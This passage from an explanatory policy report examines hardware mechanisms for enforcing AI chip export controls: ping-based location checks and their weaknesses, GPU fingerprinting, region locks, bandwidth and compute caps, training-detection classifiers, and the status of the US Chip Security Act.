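The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two methods that passed would find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not outperform pings on this measure in any scenario. Pings have an advantage because a landmark can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling. But the comparison counts only detections. An inspector can also confirm that the chip in the rack is the right one and find out who is using it, so CSET would keep a small number of inspections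 to follow up leads. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should also arrive unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

Exported chips often pass from the designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and checking it, however often it is resold. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own method at first, and after a trial period BIS could require whichever worked best.

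CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. The report also warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have received too little attention.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a later IAPS report, points out that pinging can't detect a diversion during shipping, because a chip can't answer while it is in a crate. The first sign of trouble might be a chip that never starts answering, and by then it could have changed hands several times. A late reply is also weak evidence on its own, for the reasons already given. The most serious problem is that the landmark may be timing the wrong device.

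### The identity key and the decoy

A prompt reply proves that something close to the landmark has the chip's private key. Normally this would be the chip itself. An owner can't cheat by using a relay near the landmark to pass messages to a chip in Shanghai, because the round trip between the relay and the chip would still delay the reply.

If an owner extracts a chip's private key and loads it into a cheap computer in Tokyo, that computer can answer every ping on time while the chip works in Shanghai. The landmark cannot detect the substitution, because it receives a fresh, correctly signed reply from the expected place. The response time is still a valid measure of distance, but it now measures the distance to the computer instead of the chip. A single computer could hold the keys of thousands of chips and answer for all of them.

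Current schemes for verifying a chip's location use the keys in Nvidia's Confidential Computing system, which Nvidia did not design to withstand an advanced attacker who has the chip in hand. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small physical irregularities left over from manufacturing, which an owner can't copy into another computer as easily as a key.

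The method identifies a chip by making its processors race one another. A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. In each round, they all try to read a shared counter and add one to it, and each records the number it found. Tiny differences in the silicon affect which processor gets there first, so the full record differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a random number, called the seed, that determines which thread of work competes in each processor and how long it waits before starting. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner can't reuse an old answer. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the race with many seeds and record the results for later comparison.

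Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every chip, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and used the other two as tests, matching each test to the most similar fingerprint on record. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 percent). When they used the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 percent).

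The result is promising for a first attempt, but the experiment tested identification and not location, and the two may be hard to combine. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is an enormous time by the standards of a ping test. An owner who found a way to run the race 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds. Through fiber, that is enough to hide

29 × 100 = 2,900 km,

more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. Tee and Happel recognize the danger and mention overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, as one way to gain time. A working version would probably need a much shorter race, or one that nobody could speed up.

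Record-keeping also grows with the number of checks. A landmark that checked a chip once a day for five years without reusing a seed would need 1,825 seeds. Recording eight runs for each, as in the experiment, would occupy the chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Telling millions of chips apart would probably take more runs than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel also don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives years of use, temperature changes, or transport by truck, and they haven't shown that an attacker couldn't simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. They suggest developing many fingerprint tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones might still fail another.

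### When a chip does not answer

An owner who can't fake a chip's reply can still block it. Brass and Aarne would treat a chip as suspicious if it never reports or suddenly stops reporting. That seems right, but silence has many innocent causes. The chip may be broken, in storage, switched off for repairs, or in a data center that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. If 1 percent of a million exported chips were offline for such reasons in a given week, 10,000 lawful chips would look the same as smuggled ones.

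Silence from a group of chips is more informative than silence from one. A single silent chip probably has a hardware fault, but 2,000 silent chips from one purchase by a new company would justify a visit. Brass and Aarne expect that regulators would prefer to monitor such groups, which a registry of buyers and intended locations would make possible. Silence is also stronger evidence if the law requires owners to respond and to report chips they retire. Even then, it shows only that an owner broke the reporting rule, not where the chip went.

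A smuggler could tolerate location verification, because the chips would keep running in Shanghai while officials in Washington investigated. The checks may still help smuggling investigations, since a lead can expose the middlemen before the next shipment, but they do little to stop a training run on chips that have already arrived.

### From a location check to a lock

Region locking would give owners a reason to let others verify where their chips are. In the version Brass and Aarne describe, a chip stops working entirely if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would slow the chip's links to other chips until the owner explained why its location couldn't be verified. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges that work only in printers from the same region.

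The chip could enforce the lock by itself, shutting down when too long has passed since its last successful location check. It would then need a clock that the owner couldn't slow or stop. An authorizer could avoid the need for such a clock by combining location checks with the licenses described in the previous section, which run out after a certain amount of work.

1. The chip generates a nonce and requests a license.
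2. A nearby landmark sends the chip a message and times its signed reply.
3. The landmark passes the result to the authorizer.
4. If the reply was fast enough to place the chip in permitted territory, the authorizer signs the license.
5. The chip works until the license runs out, then asks again.

How well a location check works depends partly on the type of license. A ping shows where the chip was when it replied, so in Petrie's 2024 firmware design an owner could collect several licenses in a permitted country, ship the chip elsewhere and use the licenses there. His 2025 design resists this because its security blocks lock whenever the chip loses power. A chip that someone had unplugged and moved would have to request a license, and pass the location check, from the new site.

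Region locking, however, needs a live and fairly fast connection whenever a license comes up for renewal, because the location check depends on timing a reply. An owner can carry ordinary licenses into a disconnected data center on a memory stick, but nobody can time a reply that travels that way. Some of the operators most worried about security would therefore have to connect data centers they keep offline.

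Errors also become more serious. When a slow reply only produces a lead, an investigator can find out that a damaged cable caused it. With an automatic lock, the same cable could stop a data center with 100,000 chips. An authorizer could allow more time for replies, but that would widen the circle and might let in chips from across a border. It could also give owners a few days to fix the problem, but smugglers would get the same few days. Dense landmark coverage would help more than either change, and is probably a precondition for locking chips automatically.

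*5G CATS* (2026), a November proposal, would build enforcement into the hardware. It criticizes existing ping schemes for only reporting whether a chip is in an authorized region and leaving the response to the exporter, the regulator or physical inspectors. The design uses the 5G mobile network to bound a device's location and adds a chip that can act against a device that breaks the rules. An earlier design, PowerCATS, sent its signals over the power line, where noise and the grid's layout could disturb the timing.

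US lawmakers have not gone this far. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the Chip Security Act, says ping-based verification doesn't create a kill switch. Region locking would need a separate decision, and buyers would probably resist it much more than a system that only reports a chip's location.

To enforce a ban on large training runs, an authorizer needs to know more than a chip's location. IAPS divides export verification into checks on where the chips are, who uses them and what they do, and pings cover only the first. A government that trained a forbidden model in its own declared data center would pass every location check, and a region lock would keep renewing its licenses.

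Location would matter more under an agreement that confined AI chips to a list of inspected sites. The lock could then disable chips moved to a secret facility. But detecting such a move takes much finer measurements than keeping chips out of China. Two data centers 5 km apart differ by only 0.03 milliseconds in round-trip time at the speed of light. Brass and Aarne think that many landmarks close to a site might make this precision possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects ping-based tracking to be feasible within two to four years but describes it as relatively imprecise. The same survey notes that a secure processor of the kind Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose could easily run location checks as well. It adds that if the processor were strong enough to enforce rules on what a chip computes, nobody would need to know where the chip was.

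## Can a chip be built to do other work but not train a large model?

A usage limit would stop a chip from training large models but, unlike a license lock or a region lock, would still let it run trained models, simulate weather or render films. An authorizer could allow usage-limited chips in places where it would never license unrestricted ones. Designers have suggested slowing the links between chips, halting a chip after a set amount of computation, and building chips that detect and block training.

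Slowing a chip's arithmetic hasn't been enough to prevent its use in training large models. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the US export limit on processing power, and the chip does only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic at the precision common in training. Its large, fast memory makes it good at inference (running finished models). According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20's peak text output is 20 percent higher than an H100's on some of this work. But the H20 can also train models. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. An owner can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, as long as the chips can exchange data quickly, so limiting the links between chips is more promising.

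### Fast links inside a group, slow links outside

RAND's 2024 paper calls its version of this idea the Fixed Set. Chips in an approved group, or pod, exchange data at full speed but can reach chips outside the pod only over a slow link. That link should still be fast enough to carry users' questions and a finished model's answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a goal of making a large training run take perhaps 100 times longer, and suggests that pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough. The Commerce Department's 2023 example had 256 chips and an outside link of one gigabyte a second.

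Meta's Llama 3 405B shows what such a cap would do to ordinary training. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta used 16,384 H100s, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, recount. Suppose Meta had only had those chips in 64 capped pods, each with its own copy of the model. After every correction, the pods would have to pool one number for each parameter. At two bytes a number that is 810 gigabytes, and the usual method of pooling sends about twice as much over each link:

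2 × 810 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 1,620 seconds,

or 27 minutes. Chips in training normally update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. A run of 100,000 corrections would spend about five years on these exchanges alone.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether its wording limits the whole pod or each chip. This calculation assumes that all 256 chips share one gigabyte a second. If each chip had its own gigabyte a second, the pod would have 256 times as much capacity and the exchange would take six seconds.

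The H100's NVLink connections already carry hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server, and separate network equipment carries tens of gigabytes a second between servers. The chip does not restrict either kind of link to approved partners. Regulators could first limit the links from outside the chip, by requiring low-capacity cables and physical gaps between pods of chips and sending inspectors to check the cabling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate that this would take less than a year. A limit inside the chip would be harder to remove, but would probably take several years to develop.

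O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, so that a chip without the right key can't join the group. An authorizer could then cap the number of connected chips instead of fixing each pod's membership at the factory. This would make it easier to replace faulty chips, which any large pod will need to do fairly often. The Llama run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty GPUs or memory. But a dishonest owner could try to use the replacement procedure to add extra chips.

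Some lawful work, such as large scientific simulations, also needs fast links. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a limit on link speed could unintentionally harm such work. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would block the largest training runs without affecting legitimate supercomputing, and rates the chip-level version of the limit "speculative".

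Export policy could give manufacturers a reason to find out whether such a chip can be built. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed letting a company in a less trusted country import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license if the chips had approved security features, and only 200 if they didn't. The suggested features include grouping chips into fixed sets with slow links to the outside. Alternatively, the links could slow down only when a chip is moved somewhere forbidden. The proposal rules out relying on such features in China or Russia, because a determined state might get around them.

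### Training over slow links

The 27-minute delay matters only if the pods have to exchange everything after every correction. Researchers have avoided this by letting each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a while before the groups combine their changes, and by compressing those changes heavily before sending them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 work at DeepMind that reached similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. The paper concludes that the long-term value of fixed sets is "increasingly questionable".

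INTELLECT-1 was an early large demonstration of training a model across separate sites. In 2024, its developers trained the 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s at as many as 14 sites. The sites computed separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing, so the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described a model seven times as large, which contributors trained over ordinary internet connections. They called it the largest run of its kind to date, and it probably still was in late 2026. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. With 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, the total was about

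6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about half the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training outright, and about 1/200 of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Each contributor had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at most 20 contributors took part in a round. Each made 30 corrections to its own copy of the model in 20 minutes, then shared the results. It sent only the largest 1/64 of its changes, using two bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That shrank a contribution 146-fold, to about two gigabytes. Under the Commerce Department's cap of one gigabyte a second, downloading the other 19 contributions would take about 37 seconds, so the cap would hardly have affected this run. The actual pauses averaged 70 seconds, and the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

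The finished model was respectable for its size but well behind the leading models of 2026. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in the normal way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent.

Smaller pods would hinder these methods more, because every contributor to Covenant-72B needed enough memory for the whole model. But Avraham and colleagues describe a run, from July 2026, in which no participant held a full copy of the model. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and passed intermediate results between stages over the internet, compressed about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, joining and leaving freely. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional H100 cluster.

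### What a frontier run might cost under a cap

A bandwidth cap could still work without making training impossible if it made training expensive enough. On the published figures, though, the penalty looks small, nowhere near a factor of 100. Chips that are busy 94.5 percent of the time need about 6 percent longer to do the same computation, and a system with 63 percent efficiency needs about 1.6 times the hardware or time.

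But nobody has shown that these methods work as well with hundreds of pods. Suppose a government puts 100,000 chips into about 390 pods to train a model with a trillion parameters. With the compression from Covenant-72B, each pod's contribution would be about 27 gigabytes. If every pod downloaded all the others, it would have to receive

390 × 27 GB ≈ 10,500 GB,

which takes almost three hours at one gigabyte a second. To keep its chips busy 90 percent of the time, the government could exchange results only about once a day. Lidin and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1's longer intervals already came at some cost in performance, and those were intervals of less than an hour.

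A competent engineering team would look for a better arrangement. For example, ordinary servers could add up the contributions and send each pod one compressed total, which would cut the download to about half a minute. How well a model would learn this way at this scale is an open question. The cap would probably make a frontier run slower and more awkward, but a 100-fold slowdown seems unlikely.

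Regulators could also lower the cap. Text is compact, so ten megabytes a second would still carry a couple of million tokens every second. A cap that low would slow everything else that has to enter the pod. Loading a one-terabyte model would take 28 hours, and customers who work with video or scientific data might find the chips useless.

Volunteers are still unlikely to catch up with the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the largest scale, but it doubts that the people doing it will gather enough chips this decade. This is less reassuring about a state that has already bought 100,000 capped chips, because it only has to solve the communication problem.

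Large companies also want to train models across distant sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats their multi-site runs as a separate development from volunteer projects. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Epoch expects developers to build bigger single sites first. These runs can use far faster connections than a capped pod would have, so they don't show that a cap would fail. But they give the industry a commercial reason to keep reducing the amount of data that training has to move between sites, and a cap works only if that amount stays high.

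### Counting computation toward a cap

A cap on total computation avoids the bandwidth problem, because a training run needs a certain amount of computation however slowly the chips communicate. The chip would count operations, much like the meters used in licenses, and halt at a fixed total. The H100 already counts FLOP, but it lacks a maximum protected from resets by the owner.

Capping the total computation each chip may do would not work. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each chip does 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 doing lawful work for five years at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would do about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 60 times as much. A cap low enough to stop the run would therefore disable an honest owner's chip after a month. The owner of a forbidden cluster could also spread the run over more chips to keep each one under its cap.

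The count of computation has to follow the model from chip to chip. In the design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, a secure processor beside each chip records how much computation went into a result and attaches a signed "receipt" when it passes the result on. The next processor adds the computation done by its own chip. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers with which training began, gives the model's total, and the processors could refuse to continue once that total reached the limit. This would catch a run that someone had split among many chips or data centers, provided every chip had a secure processor.

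No such system exists yet, and it would need chips to protect and verify a shared computation across thousands of devices. Ansari points out that the H100's confidential-computing mode, which hides work from the machine's owner, doesn't cover jobs that span several GPUs, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation would.

A receipt scheme also needs a rule for models that have no receipt. If chips rejected them, the many lawful users who download and adapt open models would have to stop. If chips treated them as new, a developer could export a half-trained model as an ordinary file, load it again and restart the count. Ansari lists further loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in compute thresholds, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one or enlarging a model after its initial training. Better algorithms would also let a developer do more within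 the same cap.

### Recognizing a training run

A chip that could detect what kind of work it was doing could block training and allow everything else. Outside observers can already identify the kind of work fairly well when nobody is trying to disguise it. Ansari reports that classifiers built from data sets such as MIT's Supercloud identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. They used the cluster's power draw and network traffic, and how busy each chip's processors and memory were. AI work also has a high share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which helps identify it.

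Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who disguise their workloads. An owner could add pointless calculations, alter the timing of network traffic or mix training with other jobs. Each disguise would waste some computing power, but no one has measured how much. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread over several cloud providers, because each provider can observe only part of it. A classifier on a single chip would have even less data. The H100's counters could supply some of the evidence, but the chip has no protected circuit that classifies the work and acts on the result.

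A 5 percent error rate is tolerable when the result only prompts a question to the customer, but it would be much worse in an automatic lock, which might stop one lawful job in 20.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues (2026) tested a way to slow particular kinds of AI work without classifying them. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and keeps reusing data from the L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip. Reducing that cache to an eighth of its size cut reading speed by up to 80 percent and had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut writing speed by 80 percent and barely affected reading. The added circuits would be negligible in size.

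These tests covered only inference. Training also processes many tokens at once, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. The smaller cache would then slow the reading of long documents just as much, and perhaps some scientific work. Developers might also rewrite their programs to need less cache.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to sell a chip that limits one kind of work while doing the rest well. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and run it at about half speed. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and it also introduced a separate line of processors for miners. To keep anyone from removing the limit, the software driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another through what Nvidia called a secure handshake.

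Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver that lifted the limit on some machines. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Nvidia extended the limiter to more of its cards that spring. In August, the makers of the mining program NBMiner found a way to reach about 70 percent of full speed on the newer cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter a month later.

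The limiter partly worked, since it slowed miners considerably for more than a year. But Nvidia had an easier task than anyone who wants to block training. Ethereum miners all had to run the same algorithm, because the network would have rejected any other result. AI developers can change the order of their calculations, the precision of their numbers and the design of the model, and still get a useful model. Miners could also measure their speed and keep experimenting until it rose, and owners of a throttled AI chip could do the same. Once someone had written a successful bypass, every other miner could download it, and a similar bypass for a training limit would unlock 100,000 chips almost as easily as one.

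### When using a model is part of training it

All three kinds of limit depend on distinguishing training from inference, which has become harder. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favor what worked. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation, and the chip runs it as ordinary inference.

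This work suits capped pods very well. Each pod can generate attempts without hearing from the others, and needs only an updated copy of the model from time to time. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, to arrive, and the attempts going back are mostly text. A smaller cluster with fast links could make the adjustments. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used a similar division of labor to train a 32-billion-parameter model with contributors around the world. Chips like the H20, which are strong at inference and weak at arithmetic, would be useful for the same purpose.

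Inference can also replace some training. A finished model often gives better answers when it uses more computation to reason before replying. Ansari lists this as another loophole. A state with a model just below the legal limit could get better answers from it by letting it reason longer on chips that training limits don't affect.

An authorizer could respond by restricting inference too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that very small pods would make it hard to run especially large models, because such a model has to be split among chips connected by fast links. This would also hinder reinforcement learning on those models, but it would deprive the lawful users whom a usage limit is supposed to spare.

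## Which of these mechanisms exist or are required today?

As far as anyone outside the chipmakers knows, no AI chip on sale in December 2026 has a lock that would let an outside authorizer disable it. No US law in force requires one. Nvidia sells software that can indicate which country a data center's chips are in, and developers have demonstrated ping-based location checks on H100s, but off-switches and tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs and laboratory circuits. Congress is close to requiring companies to verify where exported chips end up, and location checks would be one way to comply.

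### Four grades of readiness

Ansari's April 2026 survey covers seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It grades them on a simplified version of technology readiness levels, the nine-step scale that NASA developed for judging new equipment.

A "currently deployable" mechanism (levels 7 to 9) has a working prototype or is already in use. A "near-term" one (levels 4 to 6) still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" (levels 2 and 3) is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one (level 1) is an idea that nobody has a clear way to build. Where the literature disagreed, Ansari chose the lower grade. Ansari grades the mechanisms closest to remote disablement as follows.

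| Mechanism | Grade | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | US controls since October 2022 |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | No technical obstacle |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Routine practice |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Demonstrations on H100s |
| License lock using existing security features | Near-term | Secure boot and attestation, but no lock |
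| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters meant for debugging |
| Hardware off-switch | Requires R&D | Designs and laboratory circuits |
| Link limits inside the chip | Speculative | No such chip |
| Joint approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

The three deployable mechanisms in the table depend on officials, inspectors and companies rather than on anything inside the chip. Ansari finds the same pattern across the whole survey and notes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

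Cloud companies already practice a kind of remote disablement. A provider can suspend a customer's account or refuse to allocate more chips, because it owns the hardware. But the customer may find another provider in a country with looser rules, and a government with its own data center has no provider to cut it off. An on-chip lock would have to work against that kind of owner.

Several mechanisms have two readiness grades, and the lower one often applies when the owner might cheat. Software location checks are near-term, but tamper-resistant hardware versions require R&D. Classifiers that recognize AI training are deployable where cloud providers cooperate, but only near-term against customers who disguise their work. A license lock built on the H100's existing security features is near-term, while one that could withstand a government with the chip in its laboratory requires R&D. The lower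 grade is the relevant one for stopping a forbidden training run, since the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

Power monitoring gets two grades for a different reason, which is that it can't identify the work. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A hundred thousand H100s drawing 700 watts each would use

100,000 × 0.7 kW × 24 hours = 1.68 million kilowatt-hours

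a day, more than 460 times as much, before counting the cooling. A utility could hardly overlook that. But a climate simulation or a busy chatbot could draw the same power, and no published study measures how often a monitor would mistake such work for training.

The grades reflect published work up to early 2026, and the grade for location checks may already be too low. A functional prototype is enough for the top grade on Ansari's scale, and the H100 demonstrations arguably qualify, at least where owners don't attack the chip's identity key. The off-switch grade still seems right, since El-Hadedy's gate design assumes a trustworthy owner. Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues also gave on-chip mechanisms a low readiness rating because no functional prototypes existed.

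### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia's closest product to a tracking system is Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. In the announcement, Nvidia said the software would report data including power use, utilization, memory bandwidth, hot spots and errors. The software could also indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

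Nvidia's software probably couldn't serve as an enforcement tool by itself. Nvidia presented it as an optional service that customers install themselves, and a smuggler would simply not install it. To use it for enforcement, a government would have to make it compulsory, ensure that a regulator receives reports the owner can't fake, and decide what to do about a chip in the wrong place.

In September 2026, Nvidia introduced a "kill switch" that lets the owner of a data center quarantine AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The switch acts on software and does not lock the chips, which stay available for other work. A company could use it to contain an agent that was causing damage, which is close to the aim of the AI Kill Switch Act. But it gives outsiders no power over the chips, and the owner of a forbidden cluster could decline to use it.

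### What the law already requires

Most existing rules on large training runs depend on developers reporting their own figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

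The 2023 US executive order went further. Besides large training runs, it covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast networking. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, that is

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari found that none of the three jurisdictions had set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report or confirm that they had disclosed every relevant run. A regulator who can't measure a run from outside would also struggle to decide when to refuse a license.

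Export controls have legal force over the hardware, and Ansari calls them the most operational form of hardware enforcement. They rely on the government being able to find out who uses a chip after its sale and whether a buyer in a third country has passed it on, but they don't provide that information themselves.

### How many chips smugglers move

CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000, but it covers both 2024 and 2025, so the two estimates are roughly compatible.

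The difference between the ends of the CNAS range is large enough to change what the chips could do. If they were all H100s and worked together, 140,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (140,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 million seconds,

or three weeks. Ten thousand would need more than nine months. In practice smuggled chips go to many different buyers, and few of those buyers are likely to have enough for a leading model.

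Researchers estimate chip smuggling by extrapolating from known cases, which cover a small share of the estimated total. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling the authorities miss.

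Customs records are another source of evidence. Ansari describes work by Ramli that uses them to look for intermediary countries, partly by testing whether changes in one trade flow predict later changes in another. If a country's chip imports jump and its exports to China jump a month later, investigators have a lead. Ansari rates this kind of analysis as currently deployable. It would work less well against smugglers who declare a server as something else.

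Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His testimony makes it harder for the industry to argue that the problem doesn't exist, though it doesn't narrow the estimates.

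The hearing followed a scandal in which Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Huang has since returned to the job, disputes that the woman is a Chinese agent, and denies sharing sensitive technology.

Members of both parties were angry that China had obtained Nvidia chips in violation of US controls, according to *فضيحة إنفيديا تشعل الكونغرس.. 3 قوانين أمريكية لتشديد الخناق على الصين* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican behind the Chip Security Act, called the scandal the tip of the iceberg. His remark is a politician's judgment rather than evidence of further violations, but it helps explain why the bill, which dates from May 2025, suddenly had a good chance of passing.

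### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Act in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would need to help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

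The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the mechanism doesn't have to be inside the chip. Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, not a report that the chip signs. Pings would be the toughest option, and Commerce would decide which mechanisms count.

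The first stage covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Software location checks could meet that test, whereas a hardware off-switch that still requires R&D almost certainly couldn't. For later, the Act has Commerce assess "enhanced" mechanisms, which it could then require. The March text allows more time than the original did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
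|---|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Set rules for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing enhanced mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require enhanced mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and wants Commerce to act well before them, which it could do because they are upper limits. But a four-year wait for better mechanisms is long compared with the pace of AI development, and Commerce could decide at the end of it to require nothing more.

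The reporting rule may have more effect than the choice of mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. A chip that stopped answering pings could therefore trigger a report without any proof of smuggling. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a reply.

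The March text also lets Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip but does not require it to. Rehman considers this a mistake because the records could later help verify an international treaty. Even a complete record would omit chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place. The Act covers exports, so it would not affect a US developer who broke a domestic limit on training.

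Supporters of the Act quote a clause against requiring kill switches. The clause matters mainly for the enhanced mechanisms, because no off-switch is ready for the first deadline. If the clause becomes law, Commerce could hardly use the Act to impose a license lock. Without it, officials might argue that the broad definition of a security mechanism includes a lock that disables diverted chips, though the stated purpose is to verify diversion rather than punish it.

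### Into the defense bill

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Act and two related measures to the annual defense authorization bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to adopt similar limits on sales of chipmaking tools. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

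The defense bill is an attractive place to attach the chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the chip measures his support on December 3, the day of Huang's testimony. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

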